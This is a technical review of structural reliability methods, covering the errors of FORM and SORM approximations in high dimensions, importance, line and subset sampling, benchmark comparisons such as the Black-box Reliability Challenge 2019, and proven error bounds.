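In the paraboloid example, the second-order description of the surface is perfect. Tvedt's integral uses the same β and 99 curvatures as Breitung's formula and gives the exact values of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.31. The error in Breitung's formula must therefore come from a later step of its derivation, which replaces Φ(−β − v) with Φ(−β) exp(−βv), where v is the gap between the surface and the plane.

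That replacement is accurate only for small gaps. At β = 3 and v = 0.1, it is 3% too high. At v = 2, it gives 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, nearly twelve times too high. Most failures of the outward-bending paraboloid occur with gaps of about 2, because samples with a somewhat smaller gap than average fail more easily. When the surface bends inward, v is about −2.5, and the probability given by the formula keeps growing exponentially up to the centre of the distribution, where the true curve flattens out.

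Breitung's formula becomes accurate if we enlarge the surface enough, as the asymptotic theory requires. But for the outward-bending paraboloid with 99 curvatures, the error falls to 10% only at β = 17. The failure probability there is below 10⁻⁶⁷, which is smaller than any structural reliability analysis needs to estimate.

At the sideways coordinates of failing samples, the typical gap is about half the sum of κᵢ/(1 + βκᵢ) over all directions. This sum should therefore be well below 1 before anyone trusts Breitung's formula. The sum is 0.39 for the ten-variable paraboloid, where the formula was 8% too high, and 1.26 with thirty variables, where the formula was 44% too high. With a hundred variables, the sum is 4.3.

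Katsevich and Katsevich (2025), in *Asymptotic analysis of rare events in high dimensions*, derive a matching condition from a formal error bound. For a paraboloid with d equal curvatures, they require, among other things, that the square of dκ/(1 + βκ) be at most 1. In the hundred-variable example, this square is 18.5. But if each curvature shrinks in proportion to 1/d, the sum stays bounded, and so does the error. A surface with a thousand variables can therefore be easier to approximate than one with thirty, if it is flat enough in each direction.

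### A concrete frame and a shaking one

Barbato, Gu and Conte (2010), in *New Multidimensional Visualization Technique for Limit-State Surfaces in Nonlinear Finite-Element Reliability Analysis*, developed a way to see how curved the limit-state surfaces of real structural models are. They find the design point, compute the directions in which the surface bends most, and, for each direction, trace the actual surface in the plane spanned by that direction and the line to the design point. An engineer can then compare the trace with FORM's straight line and SORM's parabola.

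Their first test case is artificial, with three variables and a failure domain shaped like the inside of an ellipsoid. The design point is only 0.71 from the origin, and the two values of βκ are 1 and 0.05.

| Method | Failure probability | Error |
|---|---|---|
| FORM | 0.2398 | 87% too high |
| Breitung | 0.1654 | 29% too high |
| Hohenbichler–Rackwitz | 0.1533 | 19% too high |
| Importance sampling | 0.1285 | reference |

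So three variables are enough to produce a large error when the limit-state surface curves strongly in one direction. This example is a harder test of the curvature corrections than most real problems, because the corrections rely on β being large.

The second case is a reinforced-concrete frame with two storeys and two bays. The random inputs are thirteen properties of the concrete and steel and one sideways load, and failure means that the roof moves more than 14.4 cm. The failure surface is only slightly curved, with βκ at most 0.046 in magnitude, even though the concrete cracks and the steel yields well before the roof moves that far. FORM gives a failure probability of 0.0203, which is 8% below the 0.0221 from 150,000 Monte Carlo samples. The two SORM formulas give 0.0209 and 0.0211.

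One reason for this good result is that the frame's failures depend mostly on one of its fourteen variables, the load. At the design point the load is 503 kN, compared with a mean of 350 kN, and it accounts for about 89% of the squared distance from the origin. The material properties stay fairly close to their usual values.

The reference value is somewhat uncertain. In an earlier analysis of what appears to be the same frame, Barbato, Gu and Conte (2008), in *A new hybrid reliability analysis method*, obtained the same FORM result but 0.0262 from importance sampling, which would make FORM 23% too low. Random sampling error is unlikely to explain the 19% difference between the two reference values, because each has a stated coefficient of variation below 2%. Numerical problems may have contributed, because the finite-element program failed to converge for many inputs in the failure domain.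 The researchers reran those samples with smaller load steps in the later study.

FORM fails badly in the third case, a single-storey steel frame on shaking ground. Barbato and colleagues model the frame as a mass on a spring that yields. They describe five seconds of shaking with 500 independent normal variables, one for the ground acceleration at each hundredth of a second. The frame fails if the roof moves more than 4.8 cm to one side.

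The 500 variables would cause no difficulty if the frame stayed elastic. Its displacement at any moment would then be a weighted sum of the 500 accelerations, so the limit-state surface at that moment would be a plane and FORM would be exact. But the frame yields, and at the design point for failure at five seconds, the ground is fairly quiet until about 4.9 seconds and then jolts the frame far beyond its elastic range.

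This makes the surface bend sharply in only a few directions. At the design point, where β = 3.41, the largest values of βκ are 18.0, 3.9, 1.1 and 0.24, and all the others are below 0.05 in magnitude. Correcting for the eight largest curvatures with Breitung's formula would reduce FORM's probability of exceeding the limit at that moment by a factor of about 15.

Barbato and colleagues wanted to estimate the probability that the roof passes the limit at any time during the five seconds. For each moment, they used FORM to estimate the chance that the roof is within the limit but past it five thousandths of a second later. There is a limit-state surface for each of the two times, and the failures lie between them. They added up the resulting crossing rates, assuming that crossings occur independently. They found the result "remarkably inaccurate" when compared with Monte Carlo sampling. The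 independence assumption caused some of the error, but most of it came from replacing the two curved surfaces with planes.

### Few directions or many

The steel frame's surface is on average farther from its tangent plane than the 99-curvature paraboloid is from its own. For a quadratic surface, the average gap is half the sum of the curvatures, or about 3.4 for the frame and 2.475 for the paraboloid. Yet Breitung's correction for the frame is a factor of 15, while FORM's error for the paraboloid is a factor of 14,000.

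The difference comes from how often samples lie where the curvature has little effect. In the frame's most curved direction, about one sample in four lies within 0.3 of zero, where the gap is less than 0.24, so these samples fail almost as often as they would with a flat surface. For the paraboloid, the gap is small only when 99 coordinates are all small at once. The sum of their squares is below 60 in fewer than one sample in a thousand, and even then the gap is about 1.5.

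Surfaces that bend toward the origin lack this protection. For these surfaces, samples with large coordinates in the curved directions fail more easily, and a few strong curvatures can greatly raise the failure probability.

If only a few directions matter, engineers can also avoid Breitung's approximation. In a 2008 study, Barbato and colleagues fitted a fourth-degree polynomial to the concrete frame's limit-state function along the one, two or three most curved directions and treated all the others as linear. They then sampled this approximation, which is fast to evaluate. The method gave failure probabilities between 0.0264 and 0.0269, within 3% of their reference value, in about three times FORM's computing time. Importance sampling with the full model took about 1,100 times as long as FORM.

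Tracing the surface in one plane at a time shows only how it bends when one sideways coordinate changes, not what happens when many change together. At second order the traces lose no information, because the principal directions separate. But a surface whose higher-order terms combine several coordinates could stay close to SORM's parabola in every plane and still depart from SORM's full parabolic surface at the distances where failures occur.

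Schuëller, Pradlwarter and Koutsourelakis (2004), in *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions*, show that procedures that perform well with few variables can become impractical with many, while some kinds of Monte Carlo sampling still work. Valdebenito, Pradlwarter and Schuëller (2010), in *The role of the design point for calculating failure probabilities*, conclude that approximate methods may not always suit problems that combine many variables with structural nonlinearity. They favour advanced simulation for such problems, but add that even simulation may not be applicable in some extreme cases.

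### A tsunami model with five curved directions

A second-order correction can work very well when there is curvature in only a few directions, as Tong, Vanden-Eijnden and Stadler (2020) showed in *Extreme event probability estimation using PDE-constrained optimization and large deviation theory*. They estimated the probability of large tsunamis with a model inspired by the 2011 earthquake off the Tōhoku coast of Japan. The model has 20 random inputs, far fewer than the steel frame, but each run requires solving the nonlinear shallow water equations.

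The calculation has four parts.

1. Twenty patches of a fault under the sea floor slip by random amounts, which are independent and normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 10 metres.
2. A standard model of the earth's crust as an elastic solid converts the slips into a change in the height of the sea floor.
3. The shallow-water equations carry the resulting wave toward the shore.
4. The wave's size is its average height over a four-kilometre stretch near the coast, at the moment when that average is largest.

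"Failure" here means that this height exceeds a chosen threshold. For each threshold, Tong and colleagues searched for the most probable combination of slips that reaches it, computed the curvatures there, and applied a formula equivalent to Breitung's.

| Wave height (m) | Second-order estimate | Search iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.364 | 9.6 × 10⁻³ | 31 |
| 0.574 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 31 |
| 0.792 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 33 |
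| 1.018 | 4.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 32 |
| 1.250 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 37 |

The search took about as long for the rarest waves as for the most common ones. Plain Monte Carlo sampling with 100,000 runs was acceptably accurate only down to a probability of about 10⁻⁴. In that range, the second-order estimates were close to the sampled values, while FORM's were too low. For rarer waves, Tong and colleagues found that the second-order estimates also agreed closely with importance sampling. The agreement improved as the threshold rose, but FORM's relative error did not disappear.

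FORM's estimate was too low because the surface bends toward the origin in all of the roughly five directions where the curvature is large enough to affect the result. The strongest curvature has βκ of about −0.5, which on its own raises the probability by a factor of 1/√0.5, or 1.41. Even if all five had been that strong, the total correction would have stayed below a factor of six. In the inward-bending paraboloid, each βκ was only −0.15, but there were 99 curvatures, and their correction factors multiplied to 3,100.

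The theory behind the formula requires 1 + βκ to be positive in every sideways direction. Tong and colleagues also assume a smooth surface with a unique nearest point. These conditions guarantee accuracy only in the limit of ever rarer events, and they don't determine how rare an event must be for the formula to be accurate enough. The inward-bending paraboloid satisfies all of them at β = 3, where the formula gives 4.2.

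A direction contributes to the correction only if the inputs vary substantially along it and the wave height responds to it nonlinearly. Few directions meet both conditions in the tsunami model because the crust smooths out differences between neighbouring patches, turning irregular slips deep underground into a smooth change in the sea floor. Dividing the fault into more patches would mostly add directions that barely affect the wave. Tong and colleagues expect that the amount of computation their method needs will not depend on how finely they divide the problem, although their tsunami calculations all used 20 patches.

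Katsevich and Katsevich's bound would not have predicted this success, because it assumes that every sideways direction is as curved as the most curved one. For a quadratic surface with 19 sideways directions and a strongest βκ of −0.5, the quantity that should be at most 1 is above 5 even for the rarest wave, where β is about 8. The bound has to allow for surfaces like the paraboloid, so a surface that fails its condition may still be easy to approximate if it curves in only a few directions.

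The tsunami model is also simplified. It follows the wave along a single line from the fault to the shore, and it treats slip in either direction as equally likely, whereas real earthquakes slip mostly in one direction. Tong and colleagues describe the model as moderately nonlinear because the most probable slip pattern mainly grows in size as the threshold rises and keeps nearly the same shape. Even so, a linear model fitted only at the lowest threshold and reused at all the others underestimated the probability of large waves and gave the wrong rate for how that probability declines as the threshold rises.

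## Sampling methods that check or replace the approximation

An engineer who doubts a FORM estimate can check it by sampling around the design point, where FORM's search has already found that failures are likely. This takes far fewer runs than plain Monte Carlo sampling. Importance sampling reuses the design point itself, and line sampling reuses only the direction to it. Subset simulation uses neither, so it can reveal a wrong design point when the other two might repeat the error.

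### Importance sampling around the design point

The method draws N samples from a normal distribution centred on the design point u* instead of the origin, and runs the model on each. About half of them fail if the surface is nearly flat. To correct for having sampled in the wrong place, the engineer multiplies each failing sample by the ratio of the original density to the new one:

P ≈ (1/N) Σ I(uᵢ) exp(β²/2 − u*·uᵢ),

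where I is 1 for a failing sample and 0 for a safe one. For the hanger with normal strength and load, about 540 runs give a coefficient of variation of 10%, compared with 10⁸ for plain sampling. The method also corrects large FORM errors. For the outward-bending paraboloid with 99 mild curvatures, where FORM was 14,000 times too high, about 27,000 runs give the right answer to within 10%.

The engineer estimates the coefficient of variation from the scatter of the weighted samples, which can't reflect failures that no sample reached. Suppose the component fails when u₁ reaches 3.5 or u₂ reaches 3, and the engineer centres 500 samples on the wrong design point, (3.5, 0). A typical run gives 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ with a reported coefficient of variation of 9%, but the true probability is 1.58 × 10⁻³. About half of such runs include a sample with u₂ above 3, but that sample usually lies near u₁ = 3.5,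 where its weight is about 0.002, so it adds only about 2% to the estimate. In more than nine runs in ten, no single sample from the missed region has enough weight to double the estimate.

With many variables, the shape of the sampling distribution matters as much as its centre. Au and Beck found in 2003 that sampling around design points still works in high dimensions if the covariance matrix of the sampling distribution stays close to the identity matrix, so that the samples spread about as widely in each direction as the original variables do.

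A flat surface at β = 3 with a hundred variables shows why. If the sampling distribution has standard deviation s in the 99 directions parallel to the surface, each direction multiplies the mean square of the weights by s²/√(2s² − 1). At s = 1 this factor is 1, and 340 runs give 10% precision whatever the number of variables. At s = 1.2 the factor is only 1.05, but it compounds to 128 over the 99 directions. The engineer then needs 56,000 runs, only a quarter fewer than the 74,000 for plain Monte Carlo. A distribution 20% too narrow (s = 0.8) is far worse, with a combined factor of about 150 million.

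Au and Beck also concluded that sampling distributions built around randomly found failure points generally don't work in high dimensions. With a hundred variables, such a point lies at a distance of about 10 from the origin, mostly in directions unrelated to the failure. New samples drawn around it lie about 14 from the origin, where the original distribution has almost no probability.

### Line sampling

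Line sampling starts from the direction of the design point and repeats three steps.

1. Draw random values for all the sideways coordinates.
2. Follow the line through that point, parallel to the chosen direction, and find the distance d at which the structure starts to fail. This usually takes a few model runs.
3. Record Φ(−d), the probability of failure along that line.

The estimate is the average over N lines,

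P ≈ (1/N) Σ Φ(−dᵢ).

FORM amounts to using only the line through the origin. SORM averages the same quantity over all lines but assumes the surface is a paraboloid, whereas line sampling measures the distance to the real surface.

If the surface is a plane perpendicular to the chosen direction, every line gives the same d and one line is enough. For the two-variable parabola with β = 3 and κ = 0.2, ten lines give a coefficient of variation of 10%. The paraboloid with 99 curvatures needs about 700 lines, or a few thousand model runs. A poor direction makes d vary more and so requires more lines, but doesn't bias the estimate as long as the engineer finds every crossing on each line.

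The reported variance can mislead here even more than in importance sampling. In the component with two limits, suppose the engineer draws lines in the u₁ direction. Every line with u₂ below 3 crosses into failure at exactly 3.5. With a hundred lines, there is an 87% chance that all of them cross there. The estimate is then 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, too low by a factor of nearly seven, with a reported variance of zero.

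### Subset simulation

Au and Beck introduced subset simulation in 2001. It splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If F₁ contains F₂, which contains F₃, and so on down to the failure domain Fₘ, then

P = P(F₁) P(F₂ | F₁) … P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁).

Each Fₖ is the set of inputs where G is below some threshold, and the algorithm chooses the thresholds as it goes.

1. Draw, say, 1,000 random samples and run the model on each.
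2. Set the threshold so that the 100 samples with the lowest G lie below it. This gives a conditional probability of 0.1.
3. Starting from those 100 samples, generate 900 more below the threshold with a Markov chain, which makes small random changes to the current sample. The usual version changes each coordinate separately and accepts or rejects the change according to the normal density. It then runs the model and returns to the previous sample if G is above the threshold.
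4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the threshold reaches zero, and multiply the conditional probabilities together.

A failure probability of 10⁻⁶ takes six levels and about 5,500 runs. If all the samples were independent, the coefficient of variation would be 23%, for which plain Monte Carlo needs about 18 million runs. Samples from a Markov chain resemble their neighbours, so the real figure is higher. The usual formula is

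δ² ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ δᵢ δⱼ ρᵢⱼ,

where δᵢ is the coefficient of variation at level i and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the estimates at two levels.

Breitung, whose curvature formula SORM uses, points out in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* that the error formula for subset simulation ignores any bias and linearizes the product of the estimates. An interval of plus or minus two standard deviations also assumes a roughly normal distribution. In 500 runs on a simple two-variable function, Breitung found that the estimates were strongly skewed and that only their logarithms looked normal.

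Breitung also worries that subset simulation underestimates P when it loses a failure region. Most runs on the function with four identical branches lost at least one branch. But the conditional probabilities are the same in every branch by symmetry, so a run that keeps only two branches still multiplies the right probabilities. Losing a region distorts the estimate only when the regions shrink at different rates as the threshold falls.

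### A function that misleads subset simulation

Breitung built such a case in 2017, and Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, use it as a test. The two inputs are independent standard normal variables, and G is the smaller of two functions:

g₁ = 0.85 − 0.1x₁ up to x₁ = 3.5, and 4 − x₁ beyond it;

g₂ = 2.3 − x₂ up to x₂ = 2, and 0.5 − 0.1x₂ beyond it.

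Failure occurs when x₁ reaches 4 or x₂ reaches 5, so P = Φ(−4) + Φ(−5) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and 99% of failures come from x₁. But g₁ falls more slowly than g₂ near the origin and faster close to failure. The table shows the thresholds that subset simulation would choose with perfect sampling.

| Threshold on G | Probability of being below it | Region in x₁ | Region in x₂ | Share from x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
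| 0.685 | 0.1 | above 1.65 | above 1.62 | about half |
| 0.267 | 0.01 | above 3.73 | above 2.33 | 0.9% |
| 0.189 | 0.001 | above 3.81 | above 3.11 | 7% |
| 0.111 | 0.0001 | above 3.89 | above 3.89 | half |
| 0 | 0.000032 | above 4 | above 5 | 99% |

Breitung used 500 samples per level. Of 500 samples below the first threshold, the expected number with x₁ above 3.73 is 0.47, so more than 60% of runs keep none at the second threshold. In those runs, all later samples have x₂ above 2.33, and the Markov chain's steps are too small to cross the safe region to x₁ = 3.73. The runs end at x₂ = 5 and return about Φ(−5) = 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is 110 times too small. Nothing in the output looks wrong, and the formula for independent samples would give a variation of 34%.

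A run that keeps one such sample usually overestimates the failure probability. One of the 50 starting points for the next level is then in the x₁ region, which makes the region's share 2% instead of 0.9%, and the final estimate is about twice the true value. The average over many runs can therefore be close to the true value even though most individual estimates are far too low.

Starting from the origin, FORM finds this function's design point in two HL-RF steps. At the origin, G is 0.85 and its only nonzero slope is −0.1 in x₁, so the first step goes to x₁ = 8.5. There G is −4.5 and the slope is −1, so the second step goes to the design point at x₁ = 4. FORM then gives a failure probability of 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, which is 1% too low. However, the search ends at x₂ = 5 from any start where g₂ is the smaller function, which is true of about 7% of random starts.

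The function min(4 − x₁, 5 − x₂) has the same limit-state surface, but subset simulation handles it well because both regions shrink steadily as the threshold falls. Subset simulation therefore depends on how the engineer writes G, much as Cornell's index did before Hasofer and Lind corrected it. Yang, Cao and colleagues examine this dependence for systems of several components and propose an improved version in *Robustness of Subset Simulation to Functional Forms of Limit State Functions*. HL-RF also uses the gradient of G to find the surface, but the distance from the origin to the nearest failure point doesn't depend on that gradient.

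### Keeping track of separate failure regions

For their remedy, Kinnear and DiazDelaO borrow from evolutionary algorithms that search for several optima at once. In these algorithms, the neighbourhood of each optimum is called a niche.

1. Start from a random point and run a Markov chain of ten samples. Use the sample with the lowest G as the start and threshold of the next chain, and continue until a sample fails or the search stalls.
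2. Keep later searches out of the regions already explored. Two points count as belonging to different niches if G is higher at their midpoint than at both of them, which suggests that safe ground separates them.
3. After finding up to ten failing points, run a Markov chain within the failure domain from each. Fit a mixture of distributions to the results, with more weight on the more probable regions.
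4. Use the mixture for importance sampling, in batches of 250, until the estimated coefficient of variation is at most 10%.

For the piecewise-linear function, G is 0 at both (4, 0) and (0, 5) and 0.25 at their midpoint, (2, 2.5), so the test correctly separates the two points.

Kinnear and DiazDelaO ran the method 100 times on each test problem and compared it with sequential importance sampling and an improved cross-entropy method. Sequential importance sampling is closely related to subset simulation but replaces the hard thresholds with smooth weights. The improved cross-entropy method fits a sampling distribution in stages. They also spread each two-variable function over 100 and 300 variables without changing its failure probability. The table gives the mean estimate and, in brackets, the variation between runs.

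| Function | Variables | Sequential | Cross-entropy | Niching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise linear | 2 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ (280%) | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ (35%) | 3.05 × 10⁻⁵ (7%) |
| | 100 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ (231%) | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ (24%) | 3.06 × 10⁻⁵ (10%) |
| | 300 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ (273%) | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ (109%) | 3.07 × 10⁻⁵ (11%) |
| Meatball | 2 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁶ (522%) | 1.10 × 10⁻⁵ (14%) | 1.09 × 10⁻⁵ (8%) |
| | 100 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ (406%) | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ (995%) | 1.09 × 10⁻⁵ (11%) |
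| | 300 | 1.13 × 10⁻⁵ (350%) | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ (993%) | 1.10 × 10⁻⁵ (9%) |

The cross-entropy result for the piecewise-linear function with 100 variables is the most worrying. The mean of its hundred runs was more than a hundred times too low, but the runs agreed to within about 24%, so an engineer who repeated the calculation to check it would have become more confident in the wrong answer.

Niching needed between 1,440 and 24,400 model runs for the piecewise-linear function, and between 2,620 and 52,500 for the meatball function. Its estimates for the piecewise-linear function are about 4% below the exact value at all three sizes, which is too consistent to be chance. The stopping rule may be the reason, since a batch that misses some heavily weighted failures gives both a low estimate and a low estimated variation. An error of 4% is negligible compared with the errors in the other two columns.

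The "meatball" function is harder because the safest inputs lie between the origin and the design point:

G = 30/(A² + 1) + 20/(B² + 1) − 5,

with A = 4(x₁ + 2)²/9 + x₂²/25 and B = (x₁ − 2.5)²/4 + (x₂ − 0.5)²/25. G is about 8 at the origin and rises to about 26 at x₁ = −2 before falling to zero at the design point, near x₁ = −4.26. Samples that move toward lower G therefore move away from the region where most failures occur.

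FORM also has trouble with this function, but only in finding the design point. Starting from the origin, unmodified HL-RF moves to x₁ = 1.8, then −11, then 379, and never converges. A search started at (−3, 0) gets within 0.05 of the design point in one step. FORM then gives 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ and Breitung's formula gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, compared with a reference value of 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ from 10⁸ random samples.

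Kinnear and DiazDelaO warn that the niching method will almost certainly underestimate P if there are more than ten important failure regions, because it allows only ten starting points. The versions with 100 and 300 variables are easier than they sound, because G depends on only two weighted sums of the inputs and the surface is flat in every other direction. They therefore don't test the method on a surface with many mild curvatures that add up.

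### Tests on problems that others chose

Researchers usually test a new method on problems they have picked themselves, with known answers. To avoid this, TNO, a Dutch research organization, ran the Black-box Reliability Challenge 2019. According to its *Introduction*, it was the first competition in structural reliability to hide the limit-state functions from participants, who sent inputs to a server and received only the values of G. Its *Challenge problems* section lists 27 problems, with at most 10,000 evaluations for each.

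The published results of the Black-box Reliability Challenge 2019 don't identify any FORM entry, so they don't show how FORM performs when nobody knows the answer beforehand. The organizers anonymized the participants, and *Results* only plots the submitted reliability indices.

OpenTURNS's *Benchmark the reliability solvers on the problems*, an open comparison that covers many of the same problems, runs five methods on 26 problems with standard settings. FORM was within 10% of the reference probability on eight of them and within a factor of two on eleven. On seven others it returned zero, which means its search ended extremely far from the origin. Subset simulation was within about a third of the reference on 25 of the 26. The table shows five problems where the methods disagree.

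| Problem | Reference | FORM | SORM | Sampling at design point | Subset simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP31 | 3.2 × 10⁻³ | 2.3 × 10⁻² | 2.3 × 10⁻² | 2.8 × 10⁻³ | 3.1 × 10⁻³ |
| RP54 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 5.6 × 10⁻² | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| RP63 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| RP89 | 5.4 × 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁻³ |
| RP110 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

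In RP31, failure occurs when u₂ ≥ 2 + (4u₁)⁴. The failure surface has zero curvature at the design point, so SORM gives the same estimate as FORM, even though the surface bends sharply away from the origin a short distance to either side. In RP54, failure occurs when the sum of twenty exponential variables is too small, and FORM's estimate of the failure probability is 56 times too high. Importance sampling around the design point corrects both errors because that point is correctly located.

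RP89 is the dangerous case because FORM's answer looks like an ordinary small probability but is nearly three million times too low. Importance sampling around FORM's design point is still too low by a factor of 77.

Subset simulation did poorly on only one problem, RP110. This appears to be Breitung's piecewise-linear function, since the reference probability matches and FORM returns exactly Φ(−4). OpenTURNS used 10,000 samples per level, twenty times as many as Breitung, so about nine samples in the x₁ region should have passed the second threshold. Nine samples are enough to avoid an error of a factor of a hundred, but the estimate can still be off by a factor of two.

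These counts don't show how often FORM fails in practice. Researchers chose many of the problems for their difficulty, and FORM started from a single point on each. The methods also used very different numbers of model runs. On one problem with three variables, FORM used 26 and subset simulation used 30,000, three times what TNO's competition allowed.

Even the reference values need checking. *Reliability problems*, from the Black-box Reliability Challenge 2019, gives RP31 a failure probability of 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, a factor of 18 below OpenTURNS's figure. Integrating the printed formula for RP31 gives 3.2 × 10⁻³, which supports OpenTURNS's figure. The two lists also differ on three other problems.

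### Whether to look for design points at all

Breitung thinks the move from FORM and SORM to subset simulation was a step backwards, because a list of design points and curvatures explains how a structure fails, while a sampling run treats the model as a black box and mainly produces a number. Users of subset simulation can always get the right answer by taking more samples, but they have no way to know when more are necessary. Breitung therefore recommends using it only where another method can verify the result. Breitung's *SORM, Design Points, Subset Simulation, and Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2021) describes subset simulation as a disguised search for the neighbourhoods of design points. The OpenTURNS documentation page *Subset sampling method* warns users that there are counterexamples in which the method fails.

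The argument for sampling comes mainly from problems with many variables. *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient* (2025) argues that in high dimensions, deterministic searches become unsustainable and low-dimensional intuition misleads. Breitung's counterexamples all have two variables, so a reader can plot the surface and see what went wrong. With 500 variables, design points are hard to find, and even a correct one may reveal little about where failures occur. Sampling also doesn't need a smooth surface or reliable slopes.

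Gerasimov and Vořechovský call subset simulation a clever random version of a gradient search, since both methods assume that G falls on the way to failure. They see this assumption as a weakness of both methods, and add that repeating subset simulation may not help if every run starts from the origin.

Engineers can sample a surrogate instead of the slow model. *Active learning for structural reliability* (Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret, 2021) surveys methods that choose each new run of the slow model where it should most improve the estimate. One of these methods finds the design point with FORM, samples around it, and uses the samples to decide where to refine the surrogate. It saves model runs, but it can miss a second failure region for the same reason FORM does.

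Comparing FORM with subset simulation is useful because they tend to fail on different problems. On the piecewise-linear function, FORM's correct answer is about a hundred times larger than that of a subset simulation that missed the main failure region. On RP89, FORM is the method that missed the main region, and subset simulation's correct answer is two million times larger. The larger estimate therefore deserves investigation first, although it isn't always correct, since FORM overestimated the probability on RP54 because of curvature. If the two methods agree, they may still both have missed the same region.

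## What has been proved about the size of the error

Mathematical bounds on the error exist, but agreement between FORM and subset simulation doesn't provide one for either method. The simplest bounds need only the distance β, provided it really is the shortest distance from the origin to a failure.

### What the distance guarantees

A failure domain is convex if the straight line between any two failing points contains only failing points. The whole domain then lies beyond the tangent plane at the design point u*, and therefore

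P ≤ Φ(−β).

To prove this, suppose some failing point lay on the origin's side of the plane. The line from u* to that point would make an angle of less than 90 degrees with the line from u* to the origin, so the points on it just past u* would be closer to the origin than u* is. Those points would also be failures because the failure region is convex, which is impossible because u* is the nearest failure.

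Convexity also removes the danger of stopping at the wrong design point. The line from any other failing point to u* begins with failing points closer to the origin, so no other point is the nearest failure even in its own neighbourhood.

Now suppose that the safe domain is convex instead. The ball of radius β around the origin is safe and touches the limit-state surface at u*. Some plane through u* has all the safe points on one side, and the only plane through u* that doesn't cut into the ball is the tangent plane. Everything beyond it fails, so

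P ≥ Φ(−β).

This inequality holds whenever the failure domain contains the half-space beyond the tangent plane, whether or not the safe domain is convex.

If we know nothing about the shape, we know only that every failure is at least β from the origin. The squared length of a standard normal sample has a chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom, so

P ≤ Pr(χ²ₙ ≥ β²).

There is no useful lower bound in this case, because the failure domain could be a sliver that barely reaches u*.

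For the hanger with the lognormal load, G is a concave function of u₁ and u₂, so the safe domain is convex and P is at least 2.3 × 10⁻⁵. With two variables, the chi-square upper bound is exp(−β²/2), or 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. The two bounds differ by a factor of eleven, and the engineer can calculate them without drawing a sample or computing a curvature.

The chi-square bound soon becomes useless as variables are added. The table shows the distance at which it guarantees a failure probability of at most one in a million.

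| Variables | β needed | FORM's estimate at that β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.89 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 5.26 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 | 6.85 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 100 | 13.5 | 8 × 10⁻⁴² |
| 1,000 | 35.0 | about 10⁻²⁶⁸ |

For large n the required β is roughly √n + 3.4, and no real structure with a hundred variables has a β near this value. Improving the bound requires an assumption about the shape of the failure region, because a component that fails everywhere outside a sphere attains the bound exactly. Engineers have known since at least 1979 that the same β can correspond to very different failure probabilities as n changes. Adhikari's *Asymptotic distribution method for structural reliability analysis in high dimensions* cites two papers from that year that showed this, one by Veneziano and one by Fiessler and colleagues.

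The useful bounds therefore depend on convexity, which is hard to establish for a finite-element model because no finite number of model runs can prove it. A single failing point on the origin's side of the tangent plane is enough to disprove it.

### Why a limit theorem gives no bound

Breitung's theorem in *Asymptotic Approximations for Multinormal Integrals* guarantees only that SORM's relative error tends to zero as β grows. It doesn't give the β beyond which the error stays within a given tolerance, and that β differs from one surface to another. An engineer working with one surface at one β therefore can't use the theorem to bound the error.

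*The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* includes a case where the formula does well. Failure occurs when u₁u₂ ≥ β²/2, the surface has two design points, and SORM gives √2 Φ(−β). The exact probability is

P = (1/π) ∫ K₀(z) dz, taken from β²/2 to infinity,

where K₀ is a Bessel function. At β = 3 this is 1.87 × 10⁻³, and SORM's 1.91 × 10⁻³ is 2% too high. (The paper prints K₀(β²/2)/π as the exact value. That is the density of the product u₁u₂, not the probability of exceeding the threshold, and it is 9% too high at β = 3, although it has the same limit.) For the inward-bending paraboloid with 99 curvatures, the same formula at the same β gave 4.2.

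Adhikari (2004), in *Reliability Analysis Using Parabolic Failure Surface Approximation*, says that it is generally difficult to quantify the error of FORM or SORM, and separates three sources of error in SORM:

- replacing the surface with a quadratic one;
- replacing the distribution of the inputs with a normal one, which a transformation to standard normal space avoids;
- computing the probability for the simplified problem.

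Breitung showed that all three errors vanish as β goes to infinity. Most later refinements, including Hohenbichler and Rackwitz's, reduce only the last error. Reducing the error from the quadratic surface requires higher derivatives of G or sampling.

A different limit works better for the paraboloids. If many directions are curved and none dominates, the gap between the surface and its tangent plane is approximately normal, and Adhikari obtains

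P ≈ Φ(−(β + ½Σκᵢ)/√(1 + ½Σκᵢ²)) as n → ∞.

For the outward-bending paraboloid this gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, close to the exact 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. For the inward-bending one, which falls outside Adhikari's assumptions, it gives the correct 0.31. But this is again a limit, this time as the number of variables grows, and it doesn't bound the error for a hundred variables.

### A bound at finite β, and its price

Katsevich and Katsevich bound the error at finite β. With d = n − 1 sideways directions, the relative error of their version of the second-order formula is at most a constant times d²/β² in the general case, where the constant depends on the surface's second, third and fourth derivatives. They prove that this rate is the best possible in general by showing that, for a paraboloid with βκ = 1 in every direction, the error is at least a smaller constant times d²/β².

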